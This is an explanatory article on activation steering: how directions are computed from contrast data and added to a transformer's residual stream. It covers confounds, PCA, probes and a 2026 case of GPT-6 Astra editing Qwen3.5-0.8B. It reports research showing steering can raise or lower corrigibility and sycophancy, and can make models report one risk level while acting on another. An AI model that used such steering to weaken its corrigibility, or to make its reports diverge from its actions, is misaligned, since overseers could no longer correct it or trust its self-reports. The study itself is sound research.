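# Steering a language model during generation with directions computed from external data

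## What a steering direction is and where it acts

Activation steering changes what a language model writes while it is writing. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its output normally depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Steering adds a list of numbers to the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and prediction, and leaves the text and weights unchanged. Most papers call the added list a steering vector, but it is also called a steering direction.

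Researchers usually compute the direction in advance from external data, meaning texts separate from the prompt the model will later answer. They might collect polite and rude replies, record the activations each group produces, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a small file that anyone with access to the model's activations can load, scale or switch off. They can also try it on another task, a newer version of the model, or a different model, though a direction that works in the original setting may fail there. Because the method needs access to activations, almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

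### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "So long and thanks for". The model looks up the token "thanks" in a table and gets its embedding, a list of *d* numbers that also comes to include information about the token's position. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, *d* is 768. In large models it can exceed ten thousand.

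The list then goes through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer performs two computations. Attention takes a weighted sum of information from this token and the tokens before it, with larger weights for tokens that match better. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both produce a list of *d* numbers, and the model adds each of them to the running list. The running list for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

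$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes the hidden state, which roughly means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

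$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_L)\big).$$

The program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Steering relies on the plus signs in the first formula. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list the residual stream and point out that it is simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it. (They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this kind of clearing, so an added vector need not reach the top intact.)

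### Adding a vector

Steering puts one more term into the sum:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Zero strength gives back the original model, and a negative strength pushes the opposite way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, scales $v$ to length one and adds $\alpha v$ at layer 40 for every token during generation. It uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so that any difference between outputs comes from $\alpha$ alone, and it keeps the run with $\alpha = 0$ as a control. Because only the product $\alpha v$ enters the computation, a strength of 2 can be a very different push in two papers if their $v$ have different lengths.

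Why does one addition change every later layer? Write $u_k(h)$ for everything that layer $k$ adds when its input is $h$. Layer $\ell+1$ now receives $h_\ell + \alpha v$ in place of $h_\ell$, so it computes a different update, and layer $\ell+2$ receives both changes. By the top of the stack the total difference is

$$h'_L - h_L = \alpha v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big[u_k(h'_{k-1}) - u_k(h_{k-1})\big].$$

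The term $\alpha v$ reaches the output directly and, apart from the normalization, changes each vocabulary token's score by an amount that is the same in every context. But the total effect of steering depends on context, because the later layers process $\alpha v$ together with the rest of the hidden state. Steering also affects later tokens, because their attention uses the steered hidden states of earlier ones. Given the same text, layers up to $\ell$ compute exactly what they would without steering, so steering affects them only once it changes a generated token that they then receive as input.

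Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much it matters where a steering vector is added. They searched for vectors that would make the 12-layer GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence, and scored the copies by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 100 is a perfect match. Adding the vector at layer 6 or 7 gave a score of 100, and still above 99 when they added it only at the first step of generation. Adding it just before the output matrix gave 7, because only the direct term is left there, and a fixed set of bonuses for vocabulary tokens can hardly produce a given sentence. Adding it at the embedding gave 34, which is harder to explain, since the vector still passes through every layer. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the embedding captures only low-level information.

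The formula needs no change to the weights, although changing them can sometimes produce the same result. In the standard design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the feed-forward network ends by adding a constant vector, its bias. Adding $\alpha v$ after that layer at every token is arithmetically the same as adding $\alpha v$ to the bias. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) therefore use the term "virtual bias terms" in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Leaving the stored weights unchanged is more convenient because the program can apply a different vector to each request, apply it to only some tokens, or drop it.

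The numbers in $v$ have meaning only in the coordinates of the model that produced them, which limits reuse of $v$ in other models. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the coordinates of the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get a model that behaves identically.

Steering differs from the more familiar ways of adapting a model in what it changes, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, set out:

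- **Prompting** changes the input. An instruction takes up room in the text and has no continuous dial, whereas $\alpha$ can take any value.
- **Fine-tuning** changes the weights by further training. It is more expensive and harder to undo, while steering stops when the addition stops.
- **Adding weight differences** means subtracting a model's original weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and adding the difference to a model's weights. For GPT-2-XL such a difference has 1.5 billion numbers; a steering direction has 1,600.

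### Loss, gradient and side effect

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at something. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

A gradient lists how fast the loss would change if one nudged each of a set of numbers, one number at a time. Ordinary training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves them a small step the opposite way, which lowers the loss. But one can equally take the gradient with respect to a hidden state and leave the weights alone. The result, the activation gradient, has *d* entries, the same shape as a steering direction. For a small change $\delta$ to the hidden state,

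$$\text{loss}(h + \delta) \approx \text{loss}(h) + g \cdot \delta,$$

where $g$ is the activation gradient and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. The approximation holds only near $h$. A long step along $-g$ may fail to lower the loss at all.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original distribution $p$ and a steered distribution $q$ over the next token $x$ it is

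$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the original model gives "mat" a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, and steering changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then $0.9\log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.4)$, about 0.23 with natural logarithms.

The side effect of a direction is the average of this quantity on neutral text, meaning text that has nothing to do with the behavior one wants to change. Run the original model and the steered model over the same passages, compute the divergence at each of the $N$ token positions, and average:

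$$\text{side effect}(\alpha v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,p_i^{\,\alpha v}\big).$$

A perfectly targeted direction would score near zero. The measure is coarse, since replacing a word with a synonym can raise the score as much as replacing a right answer with a wrong one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same term to mean the change in other behaviors when one behavior is steered, which it measures across 67 behaviors and three models. This definition covers only the behaviors chosen for testing. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of how much steering one behavior shifted the other, so it can't replace measuring those shifts directly.

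### The linear representation hypothesis

In most programs, adding a constant to an intermediate value would just break things. The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason to expect that adding a fixed list of numbers inside a language model can make its text more polite instead of garbling it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits the hypothesis's popular form to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any property of the text that one might try to measure or manipulate inside the model.

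The idea goes back to word embeddings. In 2013, researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs. If a model stores politeness the same way, a single $v$ should work for many different sentences, and moving a hidden state along $v$ should affect later layers much as politer text would have.

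The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Steering a given behavior doesn't require the strong version, but it does require more than a detectable direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the claim that a linear formula (a probe) can recover a feature from the hidden state and the claim that the model uses that representation to produce its output. If a probe can recover a feature but the model doesn't use that representation, pushing along the direction may do little.

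Researchers dispute the hypothesis, partly because some features, such as the days of the week, appear to lie on circles. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, which covers only "some" features, can hardly be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a feature that fails was not one of them. They want every claim tied to a particular model, a place in it, a feature and a dataset. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. For example, a probe and a steering direction are both lists of *d* numbers, but they transform differently under a general change of coordinates, so one cannot simply replace the other.

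Many steering papers assume the hypothesis without testing it. Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering doesn't need the full hypothesis, only approximately linear structure that is common and stable enough for interventions to work. That seems right, but this weaker assumption provides much less of a theoretical guarantee. A direction that works is then evidence only about the model, layer and data it was tested on, and reusing it elsewhere needs separate evidence.

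### How the method developed

Steering began with directions computed anew for each token. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) guided GPT-2 with a small attribute classifier, such as a list of topic words or a one-layer sentiment detector. Before each new token, the method took the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the stored attention keys and values for the preceding text, then shifted those keys and values in 3 to 10 small steps towards the wanted attribute. These shifts alone produced unrealistic text, so the method also penalized the KL divergence between the modified and unmodified predictions. It produced no vector that could be saved and reused for the next prompt.

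Work on saved vectors started the same year with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a later overview, recounts that a single optimized vector could make a frozen LSTM reproduce almost any sentence, as well as random strings of up to 28 tokens nearly perfectly. The vector can therefore store much of a sentence itself, so reproducing a sentence doesn't by itself show that the model already contained it. But ordinary sentences were much easier to recover than random strings of similar length, which suggests that the vectors also draw on what the model has learned.

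The 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues moved the idea to transformers and coined the term "steering vector". They counted a vector as a steering vector for a sentence only if adding it makes the model generate exactly that sentence under greedy decoding. They found each vector by gradient descent with the model's weights frozen. The looser modern meaning comes from another experiment in the same paper, which averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-review sentences and used the difference between the averages to flip the sentiment of new sentences. At strength 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." At strength 1.5, the output was repetitive text about bitter taste.

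In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed steering directions without optimization. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second prompt's hidden states from the first's. It then scales the difference and adds it to the hidden states while the model processes a new prompt. With the love direction added, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. Adding a wedding direction at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

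The two prompts in a single pair differ in many accidental ways. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over hundreds of contrast pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, only one of which matched the behavior. They added the average difference in activations at every token after the user's prompt, in chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of answers showing corrigibility, a willingness to let developers change the model, rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. Adding the direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, should have raised the same model's sycophancy score, but the score fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

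## Choosing the external data

Panickssery and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction from hundreds of contrast pairs, but it did not raise the larger Llama 2 model's sycophancy score. A large dataset therefore does not guarantee that a direction will work. The other differences between the two groups of texts also matter, as does whether the model reads about a behavior or engages in it.

### Where the examples come from

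Contrast pairs give the most control, because whoever writes the two versions decides what stays the same. But the writer has to make both versions convincing, which is easy for politeness and hard for something like a model's habit of double-checking its own arithmetic.

Sometimes only desired examples exist, such as a folder of good customer-service replies. Their average hidden state isn't a usable direction, since it mostly reflects what all text has in common. One can subtract the average on ordinary text, or compute the gradient of a loss on the desired examples, which requires no counterexamples. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, took the gradient route with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, using the model's own correct answers to math problems. Fifty answers were enough. (Other gradient methods, such as COLD-Steer, also aim at small samples.)

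A third kind of data consists of the same prompts with and without an instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus a demand for JSON, a structured data format. If $x_i$ is the plain request and $x_i^+$ the longer one, the direction before scaling is

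$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i)\big],$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of the input. Averaging over many requests leaves mostly the instruction. Nobody has to write any answers, which makes the data cheap. When Stolfo and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts and steered instead, the share of answers in the right format rose from about 10% to about 30% across four models.

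The instruction method can fail even when the instruction itself works. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small reasoning model second-guess itself less. Telling it to reflect less raised its math accuracy from 60.8% to 67.2%, but steering it with a direction computed from the same instruction raised accuracy only to 61.0%.

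One can also run the same prompts through a base model and a fine-tuned copy, then subtract the base model's hidden states from the copy's. This requires the weights of both models. Since both read the same text, differences in length or topic can't affect the result, but it includes everything the fine-tuning changed. After fine-tuning on a narrow subject, a model's activations carry traces of that subject even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removes most of these traces.

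The remaining option is to let the model write freely and sort its outputs by behavior. This works for behavior that nobody can script. The labels can come from keywords, a classifier or a quantized copy of the model, which stores its weights at lower precision. But the experimenter no longer controls when the behavior occurs, and it may occur mainly in long answers or on hard problems.

Sorting texts into two groups also discards differences of degree. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) keeps them by scoring each text. For a gender direction, the score is the difference between the probabilities the model gives to femaleness and maleness. The method subtracts the average hidden state on neutral prompts from each text's hidden state, then weights the result by the text's score. No human labels the texts, and they need not resemble the final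 task. For example, a direction computed from gendered language can steer a model that is judging loan applications. Steering this way showed substantial dependence on protected attributes even where changing words in the input suggested little or no bias. But a direction built from the model's own scores includes the model's stereotypes about gender, which is useful for an audit but unwanted if the goal is only to change pronouns.

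### When something else differs too

Suppose every polite reply in a dataset is also longer. Write the hidden state for a reply as

$$h = m + p\,a + n\,b + \text{noise},$$

where $m$ is common to all replies, $p$ is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one, and $n$ is the number of words. The vector $a$ is the shift that politeness causes, and $b$ is the shift from each extra word. If polite replies average 60 words and rude ones 20, the mean difference is

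$$v = a + 40\,b + \text{noise}.$$

Adding $v$ makes the model more polite and more long-winded. Collecting ten times as many replies of the same sort reduces the noise but leaves the confounding term $40\,b$ unchanged.

Matching the two groups of examples on length can keep length out of the steering direction. In a simple model where the direction is the difference between the groups' average activations and length affects activations linearly, the groups only need the same average length, such as 40 words. The individual pairs don't have to match. Multiple-choice data can be balanced in a similar way. If answer A always shows the behavior and B never does, the direction also includes the difference between the letters A and B. Putting the behavior under each letter half the time cancels that difference.

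When matching is impractical, one can estimate the unwanted direction separately and remove it. Take long and short texts of the same tone, compute their mean difference, scale it to length one and call it $\hat b$. Then use

$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat b)\,\hat b.$$

One drawback is that the subtraction also removes part of $a$ if politeness and length overlap inside the model. Zhuang and colleagues used this method to remove question content from their steering direction. They ran 100 math questions through the model without answers, found the four directions along which the hidden states varied most, and removed those from the steering direction. This is a sensible precaution, though the gain was small, with accuracy rising from 42.6% to 44.2%.

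Some confounds come from the instruction itself. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied their directions by the model's output matrix to see which tokens each one promotes. The JSON direction promoted curly brackets and "json", and the German one promoted common German words. But the Urdu direction promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan", and the Hindi one "Indian" and "India". Stolfo and colleagues take these related words as a sign that the directions capture the right thing. The words could equally mean that asking for a language also introduces a subject, which averaging over more requests wouldn't remove. The output matrix shows only a direction's direct effect, so someone would have to read the steered Urdu answers to establish whether they drift towards Pakistan.

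### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B

In November 2026, millions of people read about a steering direction computed from eight short texts, though it wasn't called that. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the math of Qwen3.5-0.8B without using gradients. Qwen tends to repeat the same reasoning, and it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues call this native weight editing, in which a language model reasons about what each part of a network computes and edits the weights accordingly. They predict that language models will soon optimize weights this way.

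Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the project mixes different techniques. Astra identified some tiny networks by reading their raw weights, but it fixed Qwen by writing Python programs. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the steps, which took 15 minutes. Astra wrote four contrast pairs, each with one short text that reasons productively and one that keeps repeating the same steps. It then computed an ordinary mean difference from Qwen's hidden states at one layer and scaled it to length one.

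Astra spent most of the next eight hours deciding how to apply this direction $v$. The feed-forward network in each layer ends with a matrix, and its output is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns $w_j$. The weights in that sum, $m_j$, depend on the current token. Astra edited 64 columns in each of two layers:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - 6\,(v\cdot w_j)\,v.$$

At every token, each edited layer therefore adds an extra term to the hidden state:

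$$-6\Big[\sum_{j\ \text{edited}} m_j\,(v\cdot w_j)\Big]\,v.$$

The extra term is always a multiple of $v$. Only the bracketed factor changes from token to token, so the edit is steering with a strength that depends on the input. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and concludes that Astra acted like a clever researcher using known steering techniques with synthetic data.

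Wang and colleagues seem right about Qwen. The equivalence is exact, and the direction came from running texts through the model, not from examining its weights. The choice of direction also mattered: on the training problems Astra used for its trials, the unedited model scored about 9% and a random direction gave 12.5%, while merely removing the loop direction from every column of the two layers gave 33%. However, Astra did use the weights to choose which columns to edit, and the argument about Qwen doesn't apply to the experiments on small game-playing networks.

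Astra's direction comes from short synthetic texts, which Wang and colleagues found "substantially more effective" than Qwen's real rollouts, the long answers in which the model gets stuck. Barry found a smaller gap in a separate comparison. A repetition detector labeled tokens in Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, and the mean difference between the two groups replaced Astra's direction. For both directions, an optimization program then chose which columns to edit and by how much.

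| Source of the direction | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's four written pairs | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen's own answers | 65.4% | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The written pairs gained about four points on math and lost less than a point on IFEval. The difference may be due to confounding, since Barry took looping tokens from deep inside a loop and productive tokens from well before one. His two groups therefore differ in position as well as in looping, whereas each of Astra's pairs repeats the same reasoning. Still, a simple detector got most of the benefit without any hand-written text.

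These directions raised Qwen's math score mainly by reducing its looping, and added little math ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which unedited Qwen scored 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the math score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Syed removed the same obstacle by training on correct answers. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, and the changes concentrated on a nearly constant entry in each of the first three layers. An edit confined to those entries acts like a constant steering vector, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the edit's accuracy. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's scored 6.7%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed's scored about 46% and Astra's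 scored 52.1%. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2%, so examples of good answers and examples of loops evidently led to somewhat different corrections.

### What a model says and what it does

Someone who wants a more cautious model could collect descriptions of cautious people, or records of the model making cautious choices. Both sound like data about caution. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether they give the same result. They compared nine ways of computing a direction in four open-weight models, and tested each direction at the same strength on two risk-taking tasks and two questionnaires about risk. The methods drew on four kinds of supervision:

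- instructions for the specific task
- the model's own decisions in the task
- descriptions of risk-taking dispositions
- profiles based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits

Directions computed from dispositions and personality profiles beat random directions in 31 of 40 tests with self-report questionnaires, but in none of 40 behavioral tests. Directions computed from the model's own decisions beat random directions in all 16 behavioral tests, while their effect on questionnaire answers stayed within the range of random directions. These differences remained at larger steering strengths.

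Directions computed from task instructions appeared to move both weakly, but much of what looked like steering towards risk was steering towards certain words. Kocielnik and colleagues checked for confounds by removing twelve directions associated with surface wording, mostly words about quantity. The instruction directions then kept only 32% of their effect on behavior, while the directions computed from the model's own decisions kept 74%.

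The directions that changed self-report were nearly at right angles to those that changed behavior. Adding one of each moved both measures together in 91% of cases. Reversing only the self-report direction made the models report one level of risk and act on the opposite one in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. These results cover one trait in four models, and self-report and behavior may be less separate for other traits. But anyone building a direction from character descriptions should test it on actual choices, because it could greatly change questionnaire answers, as intended, without changing behavior.

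### Filtering reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, is harder to label than a choice in a risk task because it has no clear decision points. An earlier method, SEAL, splits the trace into paragraphs and treats those containing words like "wait" or "alternatively" as places where the model reflects or changes approach. It computes a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the other paragraphs from the average for these. Applying this direction with negative strength reduces the reflection.

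Zhuang and colleagues tested how reliably the behavior recurs at those places. For 541 of them, from 100 math problems, they cut the trace just before the paragraph showing the behavior and let the model continue ten times. At 54% of the places, the behavior appeared in none of the ten continuations. It appeared in at least eight of them at only 36 places (6.7%). On average, it appeared in 16.7% of continuations.

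Their explanation is simple. Write the hidden state at one of these places as

$$h = z\,\delta + \text{context} + \text{noise},$$

where $\delta$ is the direction for reflection and $z$ is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting and 0 if it isn't. Averaging over all the places leaves about $0.167\,\delta$, a sixth of the signal, with the noise still in it. Rescaling the result to length one enlarges both equally.

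The filtered direction therefore uses only the 36 stable places. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 was 18.2% without steering, 42.6% with the SEAL direction and 49.6% with the filtered direction. Weighting every place by its reproduction rate gained only 2.2 points over SEAL, because the many unreliable places still dominated the average. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, filtering and content removal together reached 78.4%, against 73.4% for SEAL. The directions also helped two sibling models.

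I'd be wary of reading the other 93% as false alarms, as "coincidental matches" would suggest. 

A behavior with a one-in-six chance of occurring will still sometimes occur, so the model may well have been reflecting in the original trace. But the hidden states do support the filter. A probe trained to recognize reflection had an average confidence of 0.94 at the most stable places and 0.72 at the least stable. Zhuang and colleagues chose the cutoff of eight in ten by comparing scores on MATH-500 itself, which probably inflates the result somewhat.

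### How much data is enough

The counts so far range from four pairs for Astra to hundreds for Panickssery and colleagues, and no single number would suit them all. Zhuang and colleagues drew 36 of the 541 places at random, five times, and the resulting directions averaged 42.5% accuracy, the same as using all 541, so more data of the same quality did not help. Accuracy fell when they filtered too strictly, because too few places survived a cutoff of nine in ten.

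A cheap check is to compute the direction more than once on different parts of the data and compare the results by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Split the pairs at random into two halves of $n$ pairs each. Let $\delta$ be the mean difference that unlimited data would give, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the individual pair differences, summed over all their entries. If the noise is independent between pairs and spread over many dimensions, then roughly

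$$\cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad \cos(v_1, \delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r}}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

If the directions from two halves of 100 pairs each have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, then $r$ is 0.25 and each direction has a cosine of about 0.89 with $\delta$. The direction from all 200 pairs has a cosine of about 0.94 with $\delta$, and doubling the data again would raise this only slightly. A cosine near zero between the two halves' directions means the direction is mostly noise and needs more data or cleaner labels.

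The halves must not share material. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so each pair or problem should go entirely into one half. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the same data with replacement, needs more caution. Two bootstrap directions share the sampling noise of the original data, so under the same assumptions their cosine is about 0.5 even when $\delta$ is zero, and a value of 0.6 would be weak evidence of a reliable direction.

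High agreement also doesn't show whether the direction is confounded. In the politeness example, both halves contain $40\,b$, so they agree on a direction that partly reflects length. Detecting this requires recomputing the direction on data with different incidental features, such as length-matched replies or pairs by another writer, and checking whether the cosine drops by more than noise would explain.

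## Computing a direction from activations

Once the texts are ready, the standard method needs no training, only averages:

1. Run every text through the model.
2. Record the hidden state after one chosen layer, at one chosen token.
3. Average the recorded states of the texts that show the behavior, and separately those of the texts that don't.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

With $n_+$ texts that show the behavior and $n_-$ that don't, the mean difference is

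$$\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h(x_j^-).$$

Researchers often use the last token of the prompt, as in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), because only its hidden state can depend on the whole prompt. The best layer is hard to know beforehand, so they usually compute a candidate direction at every layer and token position and choose among them afterwards, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes. Computing the candidates takes little computation because a single run through the model produces the hidden states of all layers.

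Sometimes there are no matched texts without the behavior. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives a common shortcut: subtract the average of the whole dataset, including the texts that show the behavior. If those texts make up a fraction $p$ of the dataset, the result is

$$\mu_+ - \big(p\,\mu_+ + (1-p)\,\mu_-\big) = (1-p)\,\Delta\mu,$$

which has the same direction as the ordinary mean difference and is merely shorter. The price is that the counterexamples are now whatever else the dataset happens to contain.

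Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the vector $v$ that minimizes the average squared error $\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$ over contrast pairs. By this measure, it is the best single shift for turning the hidden state of one text into that of its partner. The result follows from the fact that an average minimizes squared distance. It is a weak guarantee for steering because it concerns hidden states rather than the generated text. The squared error also weights every coordinate equally, while the later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others.

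### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. To use it for steering, take the difference $d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$ for each contrast pair and compute

$$v_{\text{PCA}} = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v\cdot(d_i - \bar d)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. But for paired data $\bar d$ is the mean difference itself, so this version throws away the shift that all pairs share and looks only at how the pairs disagree. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the mean difference would recover it perfectly and the principal component would not exist.

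The steering software *EasySteer* (2025) also offers a version that avoids this. It takes both hidden states of each pair relative to their midpoint, which gives the points $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. These average to zero, so the shared shift survives and counts as variation. The direction then maximizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum (v\cdot d_i)^2$, which has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v\cdot d_i)^2 = (v\cdot\Delta\mu)^2 + \text{variance of } v\cdot d_i .$$

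Variation between pairs can still determine the principal component. Suppose politeness shifts every pair by 1 along one axis, while length differs at random along another axis, with variance 9. Polite replies are longer in some pairs and shorter in others, so the average lengths match and the mean difference contains no length. The principal component is still the length axis, because the variance of 9 exceeds the squared politeness shift of 1. Keeping length out of the principal component requires matching it within each pair, not just on average across the two groups.

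PCA also doesn't determine the sign of $v$, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *EasySteer* projects both groups onto $v$ and flips $v$ if the texts without the behavior have the higher average projection.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviors from Panickssery and colleagues' setup, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The mean difference performed best on all seven. On corrigibility, the average probability of the desired answer was 86% with the mean difference, 79% with the weights of a classifier, and 64% with the principal component of the differences. But Im and Li scaled the principal component to length one and the classifier weights to the standard deviation along their own direction, left the mean difference as it was, and tried multipliers only up to 3. Some of the other directions may therefore have done worse only because the vectors added were too short.

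*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) removed that problem by scaling these directions to length one and choosing the strength separately for each concept. It tests 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 144 training texts per concept. Another language model gives each steered reply three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them gives zero. The mean difference averaged 0.239. A principal component of the differences between randomly paired texts scored 0.127, and one computed only from texts with the concept scored 0.105. The ranking therefore holds when the strengths are chosen fairly, though all three scores are low. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

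### Probes and the Fisher discriminant

A linear probe gives each hidden state a score $w\cdot h + b$, and a high score means that the concept is probably present. Logistic regression, the usual way to train one, turns the score into a probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)})$ and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. One can add the weights $w$ to a hidden state like any other direction. They can separate the groups better than the mean difference, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, because training uses every example and not only the two averages.

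The Fisher discriminant does much the same job with a formula in place of training:

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a $d\times d$ matrix that describes how hidden states vary among texts of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks components along directions in which texts of one class vary a lot and enlarges those along which they vary little. The resulting direction maximizes the ratio of the squared gap between the two classes' average scores to the variance of scores within a class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data. The discriminant and the mean difference coincide when the within-class spread is equal in all directions, as Pham and colleagues note, but the spread in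 a real model is unequal.

The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the two directions can part. Let the average hidden state be (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 0) without it, and let the within-class variances be 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second, with no correlation. Then

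$$\Delta\mu = (2,\,1), \qquad w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Big(\tfrac{2}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\Big) = (0.5,\,4).$$

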